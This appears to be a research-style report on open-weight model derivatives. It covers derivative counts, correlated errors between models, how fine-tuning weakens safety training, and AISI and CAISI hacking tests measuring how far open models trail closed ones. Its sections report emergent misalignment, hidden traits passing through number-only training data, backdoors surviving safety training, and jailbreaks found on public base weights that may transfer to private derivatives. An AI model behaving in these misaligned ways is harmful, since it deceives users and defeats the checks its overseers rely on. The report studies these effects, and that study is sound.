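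Someone who fine-tunes public weights has a copy of them, but the original licence may still limit what they can do with it. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the licence terms, and it prohibits some uses, such as sexual chatbots. Many people seem to give such terms little attention. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compared 320,065 derivatives with the models they came from and found that 15% had a different licence. Most of these changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. When a Gemma derivative changed licence, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Google's restrictions. Some of these changes probably break the original terms.

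### What researchers have counted

Laufer and colleagues collected the public records of all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. A person who uploads a derivative can name its parent and say whether it is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantization. The researchers used these labels to draw family trees of the models.

The family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 contains the original model and 146 derivatives. Eighteen of these, 13 quantizations and five fine-tunes, were made directly from the original. The other 128 all descend from two of those fine-tunes. Some other families go back nearly 40 generations.

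The model family trees are incomplete, because many people don't name the model they built on and companies keep many of their fine-tunes private. Laufer and colleagues also treat each size of a model as the start of a separate family, so the 0.5-billion- and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 appear unrelated.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead measured how much models were used, based on Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. They also paid people to examine 2,875 of the most popular models for details that the website doesn't record reliably, such as training methods.

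Old models were a problem for this method, because automated software keeps downloading them. For instance, the program vLLM downloads OPT-125M, a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses, whenever vLLM's developers test a change. For many of their results, Longpre and colleagues therefore count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the automated traffic, but also any older model that people still use on purpose.

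By one count, Google, Meta and OpenAI had between 40% and 60% of model downloads before late 2022, after which their share fell sharply. A major reason was the 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion, since thousands of hobbyists made adapters for particular artistic styles. In the year to August 2025, DeepSeek and Qwen together had 14% of downloads, and downloads had started to concentrate again.

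Hugging Face reported that the number of public model repositories on its site grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Each repository normally holds one model or one version of a model. People added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or roughly one in thirteen of the new repositories. In its autumn report, published on November 30, Hugging Face said Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

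Alibaba told journalists in August that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune (2026) reported, about twice the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted that month. Alibaba may have included models on ModelScope, its own site for sharing models. Qwen led even by Hugging Face's lower count, with 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined. Google came second with 82,506.

### Why the totals overstate variety

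Many of these derivatives are conversions. By the summer, there were 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, only 54 of them published by Alibaba's Qwen team, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If Hugging Face included all of these in its total, they account for nearly a fifth of Qwen's derivatives. Several people may also convert the same model, each at several levels of compression, and each version can have its own repository.

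Repackaged models now make up a good part of what people download, too. Longpre and colleagues estimated the share of downloads that went to models made with each of these methods:

| Method | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| LoRA and similar methods | 0.7% | 6.1% | 6.5% | 8.8% |
| Merging | 0.0% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Three groups that mostly convert and compress other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for more than 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. Their work is useful because many people could not run the originals. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the handset. A compressed model can reach new users in the same way, but it adds little to the range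 of things that models can do.

The same problem affects a widely repeated finding about American companies. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the models with more than 100 billion parameters that these companies released in the first seven months of 2026 were versions of Chinese ones. The figure includes quantized and converted copies as well as fine-tunes, so it doesn't show that American laboratories had given up training large open models. The chipmaker AMD, for example, uploaded many converted copies of very large models but no original of that size. Hardware companies have an obvious reason to publish versions that run well on their chips.

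American companies released some large original models, including Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Thinking Machines Lab's 952-billion-parameter Inkling. But a company that wants to adapt a very large model has more Chinese ones to choose from, and their licences are usually simpler. Of the 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters released in those seven months, 81% had an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29% of American models of that size.

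Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that 1.5% of repositories received 99.2% of all downloads. That 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories, which still offers plenty of choice but is far fewer than the total of three million. Lambert and Brand's (2026) study of open language models focuses on an even smaller group, about 1,500 main releases from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta.

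The 85.6% figure doesn't fit well with the earlier study. It implies that about 426,000 models had at least 200 downloads in mid-2026, whereas Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 a year earlier. A model's lifetime downloads cannot go down, so either the two counts define a download differently or people have deleted a great many models. In both studies, a small minority of models gets nearly all the downloads, but the exact share is uncertain.

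Downloads are a poor measure of importance. One of the most downloaded models is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare them. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, presumably because many programs fetch it automatically. A model of a language with 5,000 speakers might never reach 200 downloads and still be the only one its users have. Low use is a reason not to count every repository as a contribution to variety, but it doesn't prove that a particular model is worthless.

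The totals are also becoming easier to inflate. 凤凰网 reports that in September 2026, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face. Some of these may be good models, datasets or apps, but an agent that runs twenty fine-tuning experiments overnight can publish all twenty, raising the count by twenty even if nobody opens them.

### An effective number of families

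A better measure would count families of models and give more weight to the large ones. If family i has a share sᵢ of all the models, or of all the downloads, the effective number of families is

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If five model families have shares of 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10%, the squares of those shares are 0.25, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to 0.32. N is 1/0.32, or about 3.1, so the five families are about as varied as three equal ones. N would be 5 if each family had 20%, and less than 1.1 if one had 96% and the others 1% each. The sum of squares is a standard measure of market concentration called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which Longpre and colleagues apply to downloads.

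The result depends heavily on what counts as a family. Suppose the developers of the 20% family and one of the 10% families turn out to have started from the weights of the 50% family. Counting all three as one family changes the shares to 80%, 10% and 10%, and the effective number falls from 3.1 to 1.5 for the same set of models.

Figures published by Laufer and colleagues allow an estimate of N for fine-tunes on Hugging Face. The sum of squared shares is almost exactly the chance that two randomly chosen fine-tunes have the same parent. The researchers recorded 191,072 links between a fine-tune and its parent, which gives about 18.25 billion possible pairs of fine-tunes. In 119.8 million of these pairs, both fine-tunes have the same parent. The chance is therefore about 0.66%, and N, its inverse, is about 150.

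In mid-2025, more than 190,000 fine-tunes were about as concentrated as if they had come in equal numbers from 150 models. The actual base models were not all independent, since some were fine-tunes of others and some were different sizes of the same series. They included image and speech models as well as language models. Someone choosing a base for a chatbot would therefore have had far fewer than 150 independent starting points.

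The download figures give a lower number. Longpre and colleagues list the ten most popular publishers of models created in the year to August 2025, whose shares of downloads range from 16.4% to 2.2%. The squares of those shares add up to 0.046. Every other publisher had at most 2.2%, so together the rest can add no more than about 0.010. The effective number of publishers is therefore between 18 and 22. But the most popular publisher, lmstudio-community, repackages other developers' models. Crediting its downloads to the original developers would change the result, and probably lower it if many of its files come from companies already near the top.

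Having many competing laboratories does not guarantee a high effective number of models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reported at the start of 2026 that many Chinese companies were releasing strong models, but that Qwen dominated adoption, with a small contribution from DeepSeek. Models from newer entrants such as Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot saw much less use.

The effective number measures where models come from, not how they behave. Two companies that train separately on similar web text may produce very similar chatbots. Two fine-tunes of one model can give opposite answers to the same question, though they may still share hidden faults. Finding out how much variety fine-tuning adds therefore requires examining how the derivatives behave.

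### Derivatives that do something different

Laufer and colleagues compared developers' descriptions of their models. On average, the descriptions of two fine-tunes of the same parent were more similar to each other than to the parent's. This suggests that people tend to alter models in the same few ways. For example, base models often list many languages, while their fine-tunes usually list only one or a few, most often English. More than 75% of the models that list any language include English, and Chinese is next at 4.4%. A fine-tune labelled as English may still handle other languages, so the labels are better evidence of what developers cared about than of what their models can do.

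In 2024, researchers at the HiTZ Center in the Basque Country released Latxa, a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they built by training Llama 2 further on 4.2 billion tokens of Basque. Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times as many, so there was far too little Basque text to train a comparable model from scratch. With Llama's weights, the researchers could keep what the model had already learned from other languages. They could also change every weight in a long training run on ordinary text, whereas a typical fine-tuning service expects a much smaller set of sample conversations.

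Owners of rare language data may also want to keep control of it. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. The broadcaster would find it hard to honour that licence if it uploaded the recordings to another company's fine-tuning service. A broadcaster that has a model on its own computers can train it on the recordings without handing them over.

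Meditron, from the Swiss university EPFL, is a medical example of the same approach. In 2023 its developers continued training Llama 2 on 48 billion tokens, mostly medical papers and clinical guidelines, and published versions with 7 and 70 billion parameters. Google had already built a closed medical model, Med-PaLM. Because Meditron's weights are public, other researchers can train it further on local guidelines, and a hospital can test it on its own patient records. EPFL's team warned against using the model in medical care without much more testing.

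Having the weights matters even more for changing a model's political behaviour, because the original developer may not want to allow it. DeepSeek's R1, like Alibaba's Qwen3 models, avoids politically sensitive subjects or gives the official Chinese line on them. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a derivative called R1 1776. Perplexity had asked experts to list about 300 censored topics, collected some 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained the model to answer these factually. It reported that the new model answered such questions and that its reasoning was about as good as the original's. A Chinese company subject to censorship rules could hardly have offered this as a service.

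R1 1776 is a descendant of DeepSeek's R1, so it does not increase the effective number of model families. On questions about Chinese history, however, its answers differ from R1's more than those of many models trained from scratch do.

The same kind of training can add a slant as easily as remove one, as with AuditBench's pro-Russian versions of Llama. Users choosing among derivatives may have little information about them, because descriptions get shorter as models pass from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives had a description marked as automatically generated.

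## What fine-tuned models inherit and what they lose

Variety makes AI systems safer if different models fail on different inputs. Suppose three models check a program for security faults, and each misses 5% of them. If their misses are independent, the share of faults that all three miss is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

Suppose three models check for faults and each misses 5% of them. If their misses are independent, only 0.0125% of faults get past all three. If the models have the same blind spots, all three miss the same 5%, which is 400 times as many, and the second and third checkers add nothing. Even a partial overlap greatly increases the share of faults missed. If all three models miss the same 2% of faults and their other misses are independent, together they still miss slightly more than 2%.

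Models fine-tuned from the same base model could easily share blind spots, because most of what they have learned comes from the same training run. Fine-tuning can also weaken the base model's safeguards, so a fine-tuned model may have new faults as well as inherited ones.

### Why a better shared algorithm can give worse results

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is a shock that affects them all at once, like a disease in a region where every farmer grows the same variety of wheat. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without a shock.

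In their model, two firms each hire one candidate from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself, with some random errors, or use an algorithm's ranking, which has fewer errors but is the same for both firms.

The cost of sharing falls on the firm that chooses second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second firm gets the next name on a list whose errors may already have spoiled the first choice. If it makes its own list, it gets a fresh opinion. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the top two candidates on one list, and σ₁ the value of the top candidate on an independent list of the same accuracy. The second firm does better with an independent list whenever

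E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

where E is the average over many hires. In words, a list's first choice has to be better on average than its second, even when the other list has somebody else at the top. This isn't obvious, because the disagreement means that at least one list is wrong, but it holds in some standard models of ranking.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that a firm does better when its rival ranks less accurately. Under these two conditions, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, a more accurate algorithm exists that both firms will choose out of self-interest, even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it. The algorithm must be only somewhat more accurate than the firms, since a nearly perfect one would help both.

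The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit for it in one kind of hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there. But mistakes matter more in safety checks than in hiring, because a firm that misses the best candidate still gets an employee, while a fault that every checker misses stays in the program.

### How often models make the same mistakes

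Fine-tunes of one base model fall between being identical, like the shared ranking, and being independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how close models in general come to either extreme. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

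| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both got wrong. One of them can also read images, and Meta seems to have built it from the text-only family the other belongs to. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture raised it by 7.6, with other factors held constant. But two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights, so the 7.6-point figure doesn't isolate the effect of sharing a base model.

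Models with different bases can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had built them with different architectures. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Random guessing is a low baseline, because a good multiple-choice question usually has one wrong answer that is more tempting than the others. The figures also cover only questions that both models got wrong, but the calculation for three checkers requires the chance that the second model fails when the first one does.

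Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 models that rated real résumés. If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of the applicants, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Applicants clearly did not get 20 independent chances, but shared mistakes may not explain the whole difference, because some of those rejected may have been unsuitable for the job.

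In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests with no correct answer, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software turned the answers into lists of numbers and scored how similar they were. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, although different companies had trained the two models.

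For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that two answers to the same request will always resemble each other in topic and format. They found that answers expressing different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't account for all of the similarity. In a new set of 750 metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also favor that comparison.

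These results suggest that a second fine-tune of the same base will catch few of the first one's errors, except where fine-tuning changed the relevant behaviour. A separately trained model is a better second checker, but multiplying the two models' error rates would underestimate how often both are wrong. Shared errors are also a problem when a developer uses one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overrated weaker models, especially ones from the same company or with the same architecture, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given it themselves.

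### What passes from base to derivative

A fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights, so it also starts with the base model's faults. Perplexity had to train DeepSeek's R1 further to remove its censorship. A company that fine-tunes R1 to sort invoices has no reason to do this, and its model will probably still avoid the subjects that R1 avoids. This may not matter for invoices, but it could if another team later uses the model to summarise the news.

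Security weaknesses also persist after fine-tuning. In tests for *NeST* (2026), jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) worked 44.5% of the time on a group of base models and 53.8% on ten of their derivatives. These averages don't show whether the same prompts worked on both, but an attacker can use a base model's public weights to search for prompts that may also work on a company's private derivative. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) cites experiments in which backdoors remained after later safety training.

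Models can also pass on traits through training data that appears unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. In their experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and the student having the same base model.

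A simplified version of their mathematical argument shows why a shared base helps. Suppose a small change Δ to the base's weights produced the teacher, and J records how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the base and takes one training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the loss, changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. To see whether this step points in the same direction as Δ, multiply the two together:

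Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so the student never moves away from the change that made the teacher, even if the training text is only numbers. A student with a different base has a different J, so the argument fails.

Later experiments found that a shared base makes the effect much stronger but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small models that differed in known ways. Most were versions of Pythia with 160 million parameters. They trained control students on an unbiased model's numbers, then counted how many of a biased teacher's students were more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal.

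| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, training data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

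In a few results, students picked up a teacher's trait without sharing its base model. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that, in one set-up, a student with a separately trained base picked up the trait at least as well as one with the teacher's base. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes a Qwen teacher instructed to call itself GPT. After training on 100,000 of the teacher's outputs, with every mention of the name removed, a student based on Google's Gemma ranked GPT as its own most likely identity.

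The training method matters as well. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a low-rank adapter. It also depended on the instructions placed before the user's question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 12.9% without them, close to the original 8.9%.

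*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that small adapters are the most susceptible. When trained on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also transferred the preference when there was far more data, and Tang and colleagues observed the same in Pythia, so calling the effect an artifact overstates the case.

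The way a love of cats spreads between models is relevant to open weights, even though the preference itself is harmless. People often fine-tune with low-rank adapters, and some use another model to write the training examples. If both models come from Qwen, for example, a bias in one could enter the other through examples in which a human reader would see no sign of it.

### Safety training lost by accident

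People can remove a model's safeguards on purpose, but fine-tuning also weakens them when nobody intends it. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5. The figures are the shares of answers that got the worst score.

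| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca instructions | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2, Dolly instructions | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca instructions | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly instructions | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Fine-tuning may have erased some of the models' safety training, or the thousands of helpful answers may have taught them to always help. The closed model also became less safe, so keeping weights private does not prevent this. But OpenAI could add safety examples to every customer's training data, whereas a developer that publishes weights cannot make anyone add them.

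Newer models have the same problem. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, compared two medical models with the Qwen3 models they came from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger one. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on harmless data in nine languages and found that compliance with unsafe requests quadrupled in some settings. The results depended on both the training language and the test language.

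Some fine-tuned models become safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical model UltraMedical did better than its base, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe did worse. Results can also depend on the choice of test. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions with incoherent text, which automatic graders judge unreliably.

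### Emergent misalignment

A model with weaker refusals does more of what harmful users ask. A different problem is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly even when nobody asks it to do anything harmful. Betley and colleagues described this in 2025 in models they had trained to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the effect by training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and the model's score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

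Later papers differ on how common and robust the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 is much smaller, so size can't be the whole explanation. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the training answers.

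Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes several competing explanations. Fine-tuning might strengthen a malicious character already present in the model, the model might infer a harmful intention from the examples, or the training process might favour broad changes over narrow ones. The base model plays some part. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to partly predict how a fine-tuned model would score on particular questions. Models fine-tuned from the same base may therefore share a tendency to become misaligned after certain kinds of training, even if the base behaves well.

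### Fine-tuning that preserves safety training

Stopping fine-tuning early helps prevent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models usually learned their task before they became misaligned, and in most cases the researchers could stop before misalignment appeared and keep more than 90% of the task performance. Using a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment with little downside. Qi and colleagues likewise found that larger training steps generally did more damage.

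Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly offsets the loss of safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Another approach is to penalise large departures from the original model during fine-tuning. This has limited emergent misalignment in some experiments, but Feng and colleagues found that similar penalties made subliminal learning stronger. They argue that the penalties favour simple changes to the model, and that "prefer cats" may be a simpler way to reproduce the numbers than many small adjustments. A penalty that protects the original model's refusals could therefore make the fine-tuned model more likely to pick up a hidden bias from its training data.

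Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a reusable adapter that adds safety training to fine-tuned models. Across five model families, fine-tuning had raised the success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 28.4% without reducing accuracy on the models' tasks. *NeST* used the neurons linked to safety in each base model to reduce the share of jailbreaks that succeeded on the ten derivatives from 53.8% to 0.8%. A model that refused every request would also do well on such a test, so reviewers have to check how often the repaired model refuses harmless requests.

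### What this means for testing

A safety test of a base model does not show that models fine-tuned from it are safe. A reviewer using Qi and colleagues' requests would have found one answer with the worst score from the original Llama 2, and about 53 after the model was fine-tuned for a single pass through the Alpaca data. The reviewer's report on the original would still be accurate, but it would mislead anyone who relied on it when choosing the fine-tuned version.

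If reviewers find a fault in a base model, owners of models fine-tuned from it have something specific to check, although fine-tuning might have removed the fault or made it worse. A clean result is less useful to them, because fine-tuning may have introduced faults that the base model didn't have.

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever fine-tuned a model is usually best placed to test it. They work for Lexsi Labs, which makes a tool for such tests, but their argument is sound, since the fine-tuner has the finished model and knows what went into it. A hobbyist may lack the time or money to test it, though, and a company that downloads the hobbyist's model will then have to run the tests itself.

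### Records of ancestry

If a reviewer finds a fault in a base model, the "model tree" on its Hugging Face page lists declared derivatives to test next. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used the tree to find small base models with many derivatives, then picked three or four derivatives of most of them for safety tests. A company that wants independent models as checkers can also use the tree to avoid choosing several that share a base, such as three fine-tunes of Qwen.

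Some repairs depend on knowing the ancestry. One method that Seth and colleagues include in their tool takes a version of the base with safety training and a version without it, and adds the difference to the derivative:

W_repaired = W_derivative + λ(W_safe − W_base)

Here λ sets the strength of the repair. The repair takes seconds and needs no training, but it only makes sense if all three models come from the same base, so that each weight has a similar role in all of them. Even then, it may damage other abilities if safety training doesn't occupy a part of the weights that can be changed separately. Researchers disagree about whether it does.

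The trees are incomplete, and an uploader may name the wrong parent. Anyone with both sets of weights can often check the claimed parent, because a typical fine-tune changes most weights only slightly, while separately trained models don't have closely matching weights. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat a simple comparison by reordering its neurons and rescaling their connections without changing its answers.

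A complete tree of weights would still miss some relationships. A model trained on another model's outputs may have picked up that model's biases without containing any of its weights, so the tree would also need to record where the training data came from. Merged models have several parents, and *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* notes that a fault is hard to trace when its causes are spread across many weights and several rounds of training. A reviewer can use the record to identify which ancestors to suspect, but still has to test the model.

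## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

People who fine-tune a released model start from what open-weight developers have published, which is usually some months behind the best closed models. The capability lag measures this delay. For a given level of performance,

lag = date the first open-weight model reaches it − date the first closed model reached it

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. It did about as well on AISI's short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on February 5, so the lag was 131 days.

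The lag can be measured only for capability levels that open-weight models have already reached, so nobody can say how far they trail the newest closed model until an open model matches it.

### AISI's tests of hacking ability

The GLM-5.2 comparison comes from AISI's first public analysis of the lag, released in July 2026. It used 70 tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 call for one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and eight for more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

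GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April, performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and each open model still matched the same closed models.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking.

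AISI's headline figure of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's results on the two tests. The earlier figure of six to ten months came from internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. AISI puts less weight on the network test because it has fewer networks than the other test has tasks, and because a stalled attempt doesn't show whether the model lacked a hacking skill or lost track of a long job. V4-Pro's result shows that a strong new open model can be more than seven months behind on some work.

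The open models were much cheaper. A full network attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. These figures use the developers' list prices, and AISI ran the open models elsewhere, so actual costs may differ. At those prices, someone who can check automatically whether an attack worked could run V4-Pro more than 40 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run, which might make up for part of the lag.

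AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it may have slightly underrated them. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, which partly answered that question.

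### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 in July and agreed that its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. In overall ability, though, CAISI put it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025, so by that measure it lagged by six months.

CAISI combines many tests using item response theory, a method from exam design. The method gives each task a difficulty d and each model an ability a, chosen to fit the record of which models solved which tasks. In its simplest form, on CAISI's scale,

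odds of success = 10^((a − d) / 400)

so a model with 400 more points has ten times the odds of solving any given task. Because the method separates hard tasks from weak models, it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

Later that month the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2.

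The institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at keeping a long attack on course, but it had no verified solutions on the hardest set of tasks. Open models were improving quickly that summer, but closed models had moved further ahead in April.

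### Estimates of general ability

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted the closed model as clearly better if the open model beat it in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

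The average lag by this rule was four months, or six if the open model's main score has to be higher than the closed model's. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

According to 凤凰网, Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag at two to five months, based on a combined ranking called AI World. The newest measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 3, 2026). For each open model, Raschka looked up when a public closed model first matched its score on a fixed-scale index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

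Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on this index. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1. Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368 points, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 323 for Ergo.

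Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95.

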